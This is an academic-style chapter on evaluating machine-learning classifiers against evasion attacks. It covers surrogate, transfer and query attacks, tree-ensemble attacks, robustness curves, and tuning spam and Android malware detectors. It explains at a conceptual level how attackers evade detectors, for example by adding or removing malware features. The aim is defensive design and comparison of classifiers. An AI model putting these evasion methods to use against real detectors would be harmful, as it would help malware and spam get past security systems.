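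An attacker with very little data can generate more. The method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) starts from a small set of inputs, asks the target to label them and trains a first surrogate. It then uses the surrogate's gradients to find directions in which the output changes, creates new inputs along those directions, asks for their labels and retrains. The data double each round, so $n$ starting inputs need $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries after $\rho$ rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by adding only $\kappa$ new inputs per round after the first $\sigma$ rounds, for a total of

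$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma).$$

Doubling a set of 100 inputs in each of nine rounds takes 51,200 queries. Doubling it for only the first three rounds and then adding 400 inputs in each of the other six takes 3,200.

Designers tend to give simulated attackers better data than real attackers would have. In the DREBIN study, Demontis and colleagues split 60,000 apps from one collection evenly between the detector and the attacker, so the surrogate learned from the same distribution as the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and point out that removing this overlap can greatly reduce an attack's success. They found no work on transfer attackers with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, although they think this may be the most relevant case in practice. A designer can simulate this case by training the surrogate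 on data from another source, as Šrndić and Laskov did when they collected other PDF files to attack PDFrate.

### Why attacks transfer

The surrogate need not be an accurate copy of the target. What counts is whether a change that fools the surrogate also moves the target's score in the right direction. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, make this precise by assuming that the target's loss $\ell$ and the surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$ are roughly linear near the input. With an L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the transfer attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

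$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A full-knowledge attacker would move along the target's own gradient and gain $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_2$. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the full-knowledge effect.

Suppose that a linear target with two features has weights $(2,1)$ and a threshold of 0, that the surrogate has weights $(1,2)$, and that the target gives a malicious input a score of 3. The full-knowledge attacker moves against $(2,1)$, which lowers the score by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ per unit of distance, and so needs a change of $3/\sqrt5\approx1.34$. The transfer attacker moves against $(1,2)$, which lowers the target's score by only $(2\cdot1+1\cdot2)/\sqrt5\approx1.79$ per unit, and so needs a change of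 about 1.68. This equals the full-knowledge attacker's change divided by the cosine between the weight vectors, which is $4/5=0.8$.

With an L2 budget of 1.5, the full-knowledge attacker evades the target and the transfer attacker fails. A designer who simulated only the transfer attack would call this input safe. How much the wrong weights cost the attacker also depends on the distance measure:

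| Distance | Change needed with full knowledge | Change needed with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 |

Under L1, the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, and the surrogate's largest weight is on the wrong feature. Under L-infinity, the attacker moves both features by the full amount, so only the signs of the weights matter, and the surrogate's signs are correct.

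These figures assume that the transfer attacker keeps modifying the sample until the target classifies it as benign. In reality, the attacker sees only the surrogate's score. If that score also starts at 3, the surrogate's boundary is 1.34 away, and an attacker who stops there leaves the target's score at 0.6, which is still malicious. Demontis and colleagues therefore have their attacker use the whole budget to lower the surrogate's score as far as possible.

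The cosine measures only how much the transfer attacker loses by lacking full knowledge. A target with weights $(20,10)$ and the same score of 3 would have the same cosine of 0.8 but could be evaded with a tenth of the change, because its gradient is ten times as large. The designer has both models and can compute the cosine with little computation and without running an attack, whereas a real attacker cannot compute it because they have no access to the target's gradient.

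Demontis and colleagues tested which surrogates work best by training a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each kind of model on handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images for each target and another 5,900 for each surrogate. Attacks built on the strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, and did nearly as well when those surrogates had a fifth of the data. Their explanation is that a weakly regularised model's loss changes a lot from one training sample to the next, so the weak spot the attacker finds on the surrogate may not exist on the target.

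This makes the weak regularisation ($C=100$) that Biggio and colleagues (2013) chose for their surrogate SVMs look questionable. They chose it so that the surrogates would match the target's labels closely, which is a different aim from matching its gradients. It is safer to try several surrogates, or to attack a group of them at once, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) did with ten models of various architectures.

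### Queries: scores or only labels

A pure query attacker uses no surrogate model and learns from the target's outputs. The attack is score-based if those outputs include scores, and decision-based if they are only labels. Many real services return scores for only the few most likely classes, which Suya and colleagues treat as a separate, intermediate case.

With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time:

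$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{g(x+s\,e_i)-g(x)}{s},$$

where $s$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only feature $i$. In the two-weight example, adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the score from 3 to 3.2, which reveals a weight of 2. Three queries reveal both weights, and the attacker can then evade the target with a change of 1.34, the same as with full knowledge. Real targets are harder. The estimate for a curved score holds only near $x$, and an image with 784 pixels takes 785 queries for every step. Later attacks save queries by probing in random directions, or give up on gradients altogether. Square Attack, for example, makes random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that help.

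If the target returns only labels, small probes around a malicious input all come back "malicious" and the attacker learns almost nothing. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from an input that the target already labels the way the attacker wants, and move it towards the original. The attacker tests the point halfway between the two, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. With ten queries, the attacker can locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the initial gap. The attacker then uses the labels of nearby points to estimate the boundary's orientation, and looks for a crossing closer to the original. This method is awkward for malware because the point halfway between a malicious file and a benign one may not correspond to any working file.

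The query budget $Q$ limits how long the attack can run, and published evaluations set it very differently. Zimmer and Karame allowed 500 queries per image, while Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 for the harder task of forcing one particular wrong label. In 2020, *Blacklight* reported that even the most efficient attacks needed thousands of queries, but by 2023 Suya and colleagues cited score-based attacks that often succeeded in fewer than 100. A designer should be wary of calling a classifier safe because an older attack ran out of queries. It is better to log the query at which each input first evades the target, so that success can be reported at many budgets. If the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, there may be no query limit, even if encryption hides the model's parameters.

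Queries and surrogates also work well together. An attacker can use a surrogate to choose a starting point or promising directions, then use the target's answers to improve the surrogate. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that surrogate-assisted score-based attacks used queries efficiently and succeeded often, even when limited to very small changes. Testing a transfer attack and a query attack separately would miss an attacker who combines them.

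Biggio and Roli call query attacks "zero-knowledge" but point out that the attacker always knows something about the features and the training data. For example, adding code that never runs won't evade a detector that watches what programs do, however many queries the attacker makes. The attacker has to know roughly what kind of features the target uses, so the designer still has to specify that knowledge in the threat model.

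### Classifiers without gradients

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Its output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) gives an example of a tree that tests whether the second feature is at most 10 and, if so, whether the first is at most 5. It assigns the input $(6,8)$ to class $-1$ and $(5,8)$ to class $+1$. Changing the first feature by 1 is enough to evade the tree, but a gradient attack starting from $(6,8)$ would never move, so the tree would look perfectly robust.

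*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* observes that a transfer attack can get round this, since only the surrogate needs a gradient. In the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues, most surrogates produced effective attacks on random forests, even with small changes. One tree relied on whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack crossed that threshold by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. Their L2 attack altered almost every pixel, so it crossed many such thresholds. On Android malware, where an L1 budget kept the attack to a few features, the forests were much more robust. The attack's limitations may partly explain this, because a smooth surrogate gives no information about where a forest's thresholds lie.

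Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use the structure of the trees to compute evading inputs. The trees' output depends only on which thresholds each feature lies between, so there are finitely many cases to consider. The attack gives each threshold test a variable that is 0 or 1 and each leaf a variable that marks whether the input reaches it. Constraints keep the test results consistent, select one leaf per tree and require the leaf values to add up to the wrong class. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies these constraints. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no evading input exists. The problem is NP-complete, so the solver can take extremely long on some models. For those cases, the paper offers a faster greedy search that repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the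 score most.

In a comparison of seven classifiers on 100 images of handwritten 2s and 6s, the boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distance measures, although they mislabelled at most 0.25% of clean images. Their comparison with the linear models is sound because the solver found the exact smallest evading change for both groups. Only gradient and heuristic searches were available for the neural network and the RBF SVM. These searches may miss the smallest change, so those two models may be less robust than they looked.

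The same caution applies to an eighth model, boosted trees that they hardened by training on attacked images. The solver had not finished with it after a day, so they reported the best attack found within an hour. The hardened model looked the most robust of all by the number of pixels changed, but a longer search might have found smaller changes. It was easier to evade than the original trees by the other three measures, and a longer search could not have reversed that result, since it could only have made the hardened model look worse.

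Calzavara and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Their tool, TreeCert, translates a tree and its attacker into a program and computes a set of leaves that is sure to include every leaf the attacker can reach. If all of them carry the correct label, no attack exists. If some carry the wrong label, there may be an attack, or the tool may have been too cautious. Its estimate of the error rate can therefore be too high but never too low, whereas a simulated attack can only make the error rate look too low:

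$$\text{error under a simulated attack}\;\le\;\text{true worst-case error}\;\le\;\text{TreeCert's estimate}.$$

On problems small enough to solve exactly, TreeCert's estimate was at most 0.02 above the true value. When the two outer figures are that close, the designer hardly needs to worry whether the simulated attack was strong enough.

### Which attackers are sure to be stronger

Let $B$ be the set of changed inputs that the budget permits. For a given target and a given original input,

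$$\min_{x\in B}g(x)\le g(x')\quad\text{for every }x'\in B.$$

If the optimal full-knowledge attack cannot get the score below the threshold, no other attack within the same distance budget $B$ can, whether it finds $x'$ through a surrogate, through queries or by guessing. A transfer attack with a larger budget may still succeed.

Real algorithms often fall short of the optimum, and then an attacker with less knowledge can do better than one with more. Demontis and colleagues found that poisoning attacks built on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than attacks built on the target itself, and noted that others had seen the same in evasion. A smoother surrogate can help the search avoid places where it would get stuck on the target. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to use the confidence score of the top class. It clearly beat the previous best attack for that setting, but mostly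 did worse than an attack that used only labels. An ideal attacker could ignore the extra score, so this was a weakness of the algorithm. More computation doesn't always help either. *BlackboxBench* found that some transfer attacks became less effective when they ran for more rounds.

A transfer attacker may be stronger or weaker than a query attacker, depending on the quality of the surrogate and the query limit. The ranking of candidates can also change from one attacker to the next. Zimmer and Karame found that the training settings that improve robustness to transfer attacks are the opposite of those that improve robustness to query attacks.

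A full-knowledge attacker could also run any of the weaker attacks, so an input should count as evaded under full knowledge if any simulated attack evades the target within the same distance budget. This restores the expected order, in which the evasion rate under full knowledge is at least as high as under partial or query-only knowledge. Inputs on which only a weaker attack succeeded deserve a closer look, because the full-knowledge search must have missed a solution there.

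## Comparing candidate classifiers as the attack budget grows

Once the simulated attacks run, the designer can use them to compare candidates. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train every candidate on the same data.
2. Set each candidate's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of legitimate inputs, for example 1%.
3. Attack each candidate separately, starting from a budget of zero and increasing it.
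4. Plot each candidate's detection rate, or its robust accuracy, against the budget.

The result is a security evaluation curve for each candidate, with the ordinary validation result at its left end.

The second step keeps a candidate from looking more robust only because it flags more inputs overall. Evasion attacks don't change legitimate inputs, so the false positive rate then stays the same along the whole curve. The third step is needed because an attack built against one candidate is only a transfer attack on the others, and reusing it would make them look more robust than they are.

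The designer doesn't always need a new attack for each budget. Let $d(x_i)$ be the smallest change that gets malicious input $x_i$ past a candidate, with $d(x_i)=0$ if the candidate already misses it. The detection rate at budget $\varepsilon$ is then the share of the $n$ malicious inputs that need a larger change:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big].$$

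For a linear filter with present-or-absent features, the attacker changes features in order of weight, largest first, and the designer records how many changes it takes for the score to fall below the threshold. If the attack works at one fixed budget, as PGD does, the designer must repeat it at each budget. An input that evades the classifier at one budget counts as evading it at every larger budget.

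The Cagliari group was already drawing such curves when *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using them instead of single-budget measurements for image classifiers.

### Steep, gradual and crossing curves

The curve falls steeply when many inputs lie at about the same distance from the decision boundary, because a small increase in the budget is then enough to move them all across it, and gradually when the distances vary. A classifier whose curve stays flat and then drops steeply may still be the better choice if attackers can't reach the budget at which it drops.

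If one candidate's curve is higher at every budget an attacker might have, the designer can choose it without knowing the budget, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give an example with two classifiers that make no errors on clean data. At budget $\varepsilon$, the first misclassifies half the attacked points and the second none. At $2\varepsilon$, the first still misclassifies half, but the second misclassifies all. They also prove that for any two sets of budgets with no member in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second.

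Crossings also happen with real models. Risse and colleagues attacked published classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, under an L-infinity budget. A budget of 1/255 allows each colour value to change by one step out of 255. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results for four training methods are:

| Training method | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
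|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training plus a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalties for two distance measures | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget and last at the largest, and all three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for these images. Yet 12 of the 22 recent robustness papers that Risse and colleagues checked reported results at only one budget.

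A bend in the accuracy curve can also be a warning. Two of the tested models, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing, began to lose accuracy at a different rate near an attack budget of 0.1, the budget used in their training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past 0.1. A designer who measured robust accuracy only at 0.1 would see the benefit of this training but miss the drop at larger budgets.

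The distance measure also affects whether curves cross. For a linear classifier whose features can take any value, the smallest successful change is the score divided by a norm of the weights: the largest absolute weight for L1, the L2 norm for L2, and the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity. Switching measures therefore only stretches or shrinks each curve, but the factor depends on the classifier's weights, so two curves that cross under L2 may not cross under L1.

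### Eight spam filters

Biggio, Fumera and Roli used the procedure to choose a spam filter. They considered two linear classifiers, an SVM and logistic regression, which fits its weights so that the score gives the probability that a message is spam. The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. They trained on the first 10,000 emails in chronological order and tested on the next 10,000. They tried each classifier with the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 most informative words from the training emails as features, which made eight candidates.

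The attacker was the full-knowledge spammer from the threat model, who may change up to $n_{\max}$ words. To measure performance they used a partial area under the ROC curve, the curve that plots the detection rate (TP) against the false positive rate (FP):

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{10\%}=\int_0^{0.1}\mathrm{TP}(\mathrm{FP})\,d\mathrm{FP}.$$

A perfect filter scores 0.1, and multiplying the result by ten gives the average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. The designer doesn't have to pick a single threshold to use this measure. The attack doesn't depend on the threshold either, because the spammer lowers the message's score as far as $n_{\max}$ changes allow instead of stopping once the message gets through. The drawback is that the measure weights a false positive rate of 9% as heavily as one of 0.1%, although hardly anyone would tolerate a filter that blocks 9% of legitimate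 messages.

The eight filters performed almost the same in ordinary validation. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly beat the other seven at every budget, so choosing it did not require guessing how many words spammers would change. Choosing it also did not reduce performance on clean mail.

The advantage was gone by 50 changed words, however, because every filter's score had reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50. At a score of zero, all the spam got through, even at thresholds that would block 10% of legitimate mail. A spammer can easily add 50 words but needs a lot of knowledge to pick the best 50. The winning filter is therefore useful mainly against spammers who make fewer changes or choose their words less well.

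The result is also weaker evidence about the two algorithms than about the eight filters, because Biggio, Fumera and Roli chose the SVMs' constant $C$ by cross-validation on unattacked mail. Choosing $C$ with the attack in mind might have narrowed the gap.

### Why evenly spread weights help

Two linear filters can agree on clean data and still differ under attack because the attacker exploits individual weights, while clean performance depends on their sum. Take two detectors with four features, each present (1) or absent (0) in a file. Both flag a file if the weights of its features add up to at least 2. A malicious file has all four features, and the attacker removes the most heavily weighted ones first. The table gives the score minus the threshold, so a negative number means that the file gets through:

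| Features removed | Weights (4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Weights (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.75 |

The clean scores are identical, but the attacker needs one removal to evade the first detector and three to evade the second.

Demontis and colleagues turned this idea into a bound in their 2017 study of Android malware. Suppose that the features lie between 0 and 1 and that the attacker changes $K$ of them, turning $x$ into $x'$. Let $|w_{(1)}|\ge|w_{(2)}|\ge\dots$ be the sizes of the weights in descending order. Then the average fall in the score $f$ per changed feature satisfies

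$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K}\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\le\;\max_j|w_j|.$$

Scaling the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1 makes classifiers comparable. With $d$ features, the largest absolute weight then ranges from $1/d$, when all weights are equally large, to 1, when a single feature has all the weight. For the two detectors in the table, it is 0.8 and 0.25. Earlier methods spread the weight across features based on intuition, and the bound justifies doing so by limiting the largest weight.

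Spreading the weights evenly can lower clean accuracy. A malicious file that has only the first feature scores 4 on the first detector, which flags it, and 1.25 on the second, which misses it. The second detector flags a file only when it shows several signs of malice, so it suits data in which malicious files usually show several.

The benefit of evenly spread weights also depends on how the attacker distributes the changes, as the earlier comparison of distance measures suggests. In *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) compared SVMs that tell handwritten 9s from 8s. Those with evenly spread weights held up better against sparse attacks, which change a few pixels a lot, while standard SVMs held up better against dense attacks, which change many pixels slightly.

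### Bounded weights against Android malware

To apply the idea to DREBIN, the linear SVM for Android apps, Demontis and colleagues added limits to the usual SVM training problem:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\text{lb}}\le w_k\le w^{\text{ub}}\text{ for every }k.$$

The result is Sec-SVM, the hardened detector that later failed against transplanted code. The experiments compared it with the standard SVM and, because averaging also evens out the weights, with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and 50% of the features. The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Only the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features were kept, and the results were averaged over ten random splits.

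Of the five attackers in the Android study, the three who know the features work through them in the same greedy way and differ only in the weights they use for the ordering. The mimicry attacker, who has no trained classifier to take weights from, estimates each one from how common the feature is in the two kinds of app:

$$\hat w_k=p(x_k=1\mid\text{malware})-p(x_k=1\mid\text{benign}).$$

At a false positive rate of 1%, the averaged SVMs detected over 96% of unmodified malware, and the standard SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. Under the full-knowledge attack, changing two features was enough to cut the standard SVM's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give a ratio of 7.5. Most of this difference comes from the classifiers' weights. Changing one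 feature could lower the score by about 2.5 for the standard SVM, 1 for the averaged SVMs and 0.5 for Sec-SVM.

Sec-SVM also did better against the limited-knowledge attacker. The mimicry attack was less effective at small budgets, but after many changes it made the malware's features almost identical to those of benign apps. No learning algorithm can separate inputs whose features match, so when every candidate fails at the largest budgets, the designer should look for better features instead of another classifier.

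A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, performed significantly worse even without an attack. In this case, restricting the features reduced performance more than bounding the weights did.

Demontis and colleagues set the two bounds by five-fold cross-validation, trying 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the upper bound and −0.1, −0.5 and −1 for the lower. They kept $C=1$ for every classifier, because changing it had made little difference to clean accuracy in preliminary tests. The chosen pair maximised

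$$A+\lambda S,\qquad S=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}A_m,$$

where $A$ is the detection rate on unmodified malware and $A_m$ the rate after a full-knowledge attacker has changed up to $m$ features. They set $\lambda=0.01$ to protect clean performance. With that value, a gain of 50 points in average detection under attack counts for as much as half a point on clean data, so $S$ did little more than decide between settings that were nearly tied.

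The number of changed features doesn't fully measure the attacker's effort. Attacks on the standard SVM mostly added features, while attacks on Sec-SVM tended to remove them. Removing a feature is harder, because the attacker has to hide a call that the app needs, and a mistake can stop the app from running. Fifteen changes against Sec-SVM may therefore take more than 7.5 times as much effort as two against the standard SVM. The later attack with transplanted code, though, added features with little effort.

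Researchers still use both the detector and the procedure. *REPLICANT* (2026), an evaluation with 379,680 attacks on real apps, lists Sec-SVM as the robust variant of the DREBIN classifier. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the ELSA-RAMD competition, in which one track measures Android detectors against increasing manipulation of DREBIN's features. A second track uses attacks on actual apps, which helps show whether detectors that withstand changes to feature values also withstand practical attacks.

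### Reducing a curve to one number

With many candidates, or in an automatic search, the designer needs a single number for each curve. The three usual choices all describe the distribution of $d(x_i)$, the smallest successful changes:

- **Accuracy at one budget** is the share of inputs with $d(x_i)$ above that budget.
- **The median smallest successful change** is the budget at which the curve falls to 50%.
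- **The area under the curve** is the average of $d(x_i)$, because $\int_0^\infty\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_i d(x_i)$.

If one candidate's curve is never below another's, none of these numbers can rank it lower. When curves cross, they can disagree. Suppose that five malicious files need changes of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 to evade candidate A, and changes of 1, 1, 2, 10 and 10 to evade candidate B:

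| Summary | A | B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at budget 2 | 100% | 40% | A |
| Detection rate at budget 4 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median smallest successful change | 3 | 2 | A |
| Area under the whole curve | 3 | 4.8 | B |
| Area up to budget 4 | 3 | 2.4 | A |

Accuracy at a single budget is the easiest measure to explain, and the right one if the budget reflects a real limit on the attacker. It is misleading when the budget is only a convention, especially if a candidate was trained for that budget. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) compares an adversarially trained digit classifier with Binary ABS, which classifies an image by how well each of ten generative models, one per digit, can reproduce it. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained model had 88% accuracy and Binary ABS had 77%. But the smallest change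 that fooled the model had a median size of 0.34 for the adversarially trained model and 0.44 for Binary ABS, so Binary ABS would be more accurate at a budget of 0.35.

The paper introduced Binary ABS, so its preference for the median is unsurprising, but its figures support the complaint about the budget. The adversarially trained model, optimised for a budget of 0.3, lost 38 percentage points of accuracy when the budget rose to 0.34.

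The median needs no chosen budget and is barely affected by a few extreme values, so Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used it to rank models in the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a competition between attacks and image classifiers. For each image, they took the smallest change that any of the five best attacks had found, and they scored each model by the median over all images. When an attack found nothing, they substituted a plain grey image, which kept every distance finite. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that without such a rule, the median is infinite if an attack fails on more than half of the samples.

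For a malware detector, the budget at which detection falls below, say, 90% is often more useful than the median, which is the budget at which half the malware gets through. Most operators would consider the detector broken long before that, and the 90% point is just as easy to read from the curve.

The area uses the whole curve, but inputs that are very hard to evade can dominate it. In the example, B has the larger area because of two files that need changes of 10, although three of its five files are easier to evade than any of A's. Measuring the area only up to a maximum plausible budget $E$ limits this effect, since the result is the average of $d(x_i)$ with every value above $E$ replaced by $E$. The security term $S$ in the Android study is a version of this capped area, with $M$ as the maximum. It is best to choose the summary before seeing the curves, because when they cross there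 is often some summary that favours a preferred candidate.

### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

All these numbers require good estimates of $d(x_i)$. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful change, instead of testing whether one exists within a given budget. No single attack of this kind is best on every input, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) runs several and keeps the smallest change found for each input.

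Running every attack in full would take a lot of compute, so they build a smaller ensemble step by step. At each step, they give more queries to the attack that most reduces the gap, per added query, between the measured curve and the curve from the full collection. A query is one pass through the model to compute either its output or a gradient. This produces ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input, each extending the previous one.

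They chose the ensembles using 17 image classifiers and tested them on 13 others, where the ensembles were almost as effective. They also compared them with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that evaluators run at one budget. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest ensemble was the stronger attack under L2, leaving robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average, and slightly weaker under L-infinity, leaving it 0.2 points higher. A designer who uses the ensemble to measure the whole curve of robust accuracy against attack budget therefore loses very little attack strength at the usual budgets.

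Scionis and colleagues propose ranking classifiers by the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which is the area under a classifier's curve divided by the area for an ideal defender who could switch classifiers from one input to the next. For each input, the ideal defender gets the largest $d(x_i)$ that any classifier in the comparison achieves. The divisor is the same for every candidate, so adding another candidate can change the existing candidates' scores but not their order.

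The DOI can give a very different ranking from accuracy at one budget. These are three of their 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers under L2, with the positions worked out from their figures for the largest ensemble:

| Classifier | Distance measure used in training | Robust accuracy at budget 0.5 | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | L1 | 62.2% (14th) | 73.9% (3rd) |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 58.9% (15th) | 60.4% (7th) |
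| C19 | L-infinity | 70.3% (5th) | 59.5% (8th) |

C19 beats C9 by more than 11 points at the usual budget, but C9's curve falls more slowly, which gives it a slightly larger area under the curve. That difference in area is under one point on 1,000 images, so it may be sampling error. C8's rise from 14th to 3rd is much less likely to be. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places in the ranking.

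A designer who cares only about faint changes still has good reason to prefer C19 to C8, because the DOI gives full weight to budgets at which the changes may be obvious to anyone who looks at the image. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider where along the curve robustness matters for their purpose. The DOI avoids choosing a single budget by treating all budgets as equally important, which is also a judgement about the attacker.

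The nested ensembles can save work on poor candidates, whichever summary the designer prefers. More queries can lower a measured curve but never raise it. If a new candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is below the current model's curve after 12,000, the designer can reject the candidate without running the remaining 8,000. In one such case, C9 was below another classifier, C6, at every L-infinity budget after a third of the queries. The shortcut works only for rejection, since a candidate that looks better after 4,000 queries may look worse after 12,000.

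Even rejecting a candidate assumes the attacks work about equally well on both models. The current model's curve is also only an upper estimate, and if the attacks fail on it for technical reasons, the designer may reject a more robust candidate. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they can't give a fair comparison between a neural network and a random forest.

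## Tuning hyperparameters against a simulated attacker

A classifier's place in such a comparison depends partly on its hyperparameters. In the spam-filter comparison, Biggio and colleagues tuned the SVMs on unattacked mail, which may have put them at a disadvantage. A designer can instead put the simulated attacker inside the tuning loop:

1. Split the labelled data into training, validation and test sets.
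2. Train a model on the training set with one combination of settings.
3. Attack the validation set, building the attack against this particular model.
4. Record the model's performance on the clean and the attacked validation data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other combinations and choose one by a rule fixed in advance.
6. Measure the chosen model on the test set, with a stronger attack than the one used for tuning.

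For a detector, the designer also resets the threshold before each attack, as when comparing candidates.

The last step guards against two problems. After many trials, the winning combination may have scored well partly by luck on the validation examples, so the test set has to be separate. The combination may also do well only against the attack used for tuning, and testing it on new examples with the same attack would not show that.

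Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, ran into the second problem. They compared ways of training a network to keep images far from its decision boundary, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 5,000 for validation. During training, they attacked 1,024 of the validation images with 20-step PGD and kept the version of the network that did best on them. They then tested the finished networks with APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD, and with AutoAttack, which includes APGD-CE. One of the settings they varied was the weight on the part of the loss that rewards distance from the boundary:

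| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| Simple method, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART, a more complex method | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

A designer who relied on APGD-CE would pick the second row, which has almost no robustness to AutoAttack. Raising the weight seemed to add more than 22 points of robust accuracy, but nearly all of that gain was specific to APGD-CE.

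Running the strongest attack on every combination may take too much compute. A reasonable compromise is to tune with a faster attack and then run the stronger one on a shortlist, still using validation data. If the designer chooses another model after discovering a failure on the test set, the test set has become part of the tuning.

### Three objectives

The loop gives two numbers for each combination, so the designer needs a rule for trading them off. The simplest is a weighted sum. With clean error $E(h)$ and error under attack $E_{\text{att}}(h)$ for settings $h$, the designer solves

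$$\min_h\; w\,E(h)+(1-w)\,E_{\text{att}}(h).$$

If all errors are equally harmful and a known share of inputs will be manipulated, $1-w$ should equal that share. Equal weights therefore suit a system in which half the inputs are manipulated.

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy instead. If ordinary training achieves clean accuracy $A_0$ and the designer will give up at most $\beta$, the problem is

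$$\max_h\; A_{\text{att}}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(h)>A_0-\beta,$$

where $A$ and $A_{\text{att}}$ are clean and robust accuracy. They tested this on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The table shows ordinary training and two of the settings they found, with an equally weighted average added:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average |
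|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 99.3% | 0.4% | 49.9% |
| 22% of images attacked, training budget 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% | 62.0% |
| 48% of images attacked, training budget 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% | 55.5% |

They found the middle setting with a limit of 14 points and the last setting with no limit. With a limit of 30 points, the rule would also select the last setting, losing 14.7 points of clean accuracy to gain 1.7 points of robust accuracy. The weighted sum makes that trade only if the weight on clean error is below about 0.10.

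A limit that holds on validation data can also fail on new data. For handwritten digits, Duesterwald and colleagues set a limit of 1.6 points on the drop in accuracy, but their reported accuracy fell by about 1.8 points, from 99.8% to 98.01%.

The third approach keeps the Pareto front, which is all the settings that no other setting beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. All three rows in the table would be on the front if they were the only candidates. The front shows how much of one measure must be given up to improve the other, so the designer can see this before choosing a weight or a limit. It needs no extra training because the loop has already recorded both measures.

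The front can also contain settings that are not optimal for any weight. Suppose a fourth setting had 93% clean and 15% robust accuracy. None of the other three beats it on both measures, and it would be the best choice under a limit of 7 points. But for any weight, one of the others has a better weighted sum, because the fourth point lies below the line between the points for the first two rows. A designer who wants to draw the front should therefore vary the limit $\beta$ rather than the weight $w$.

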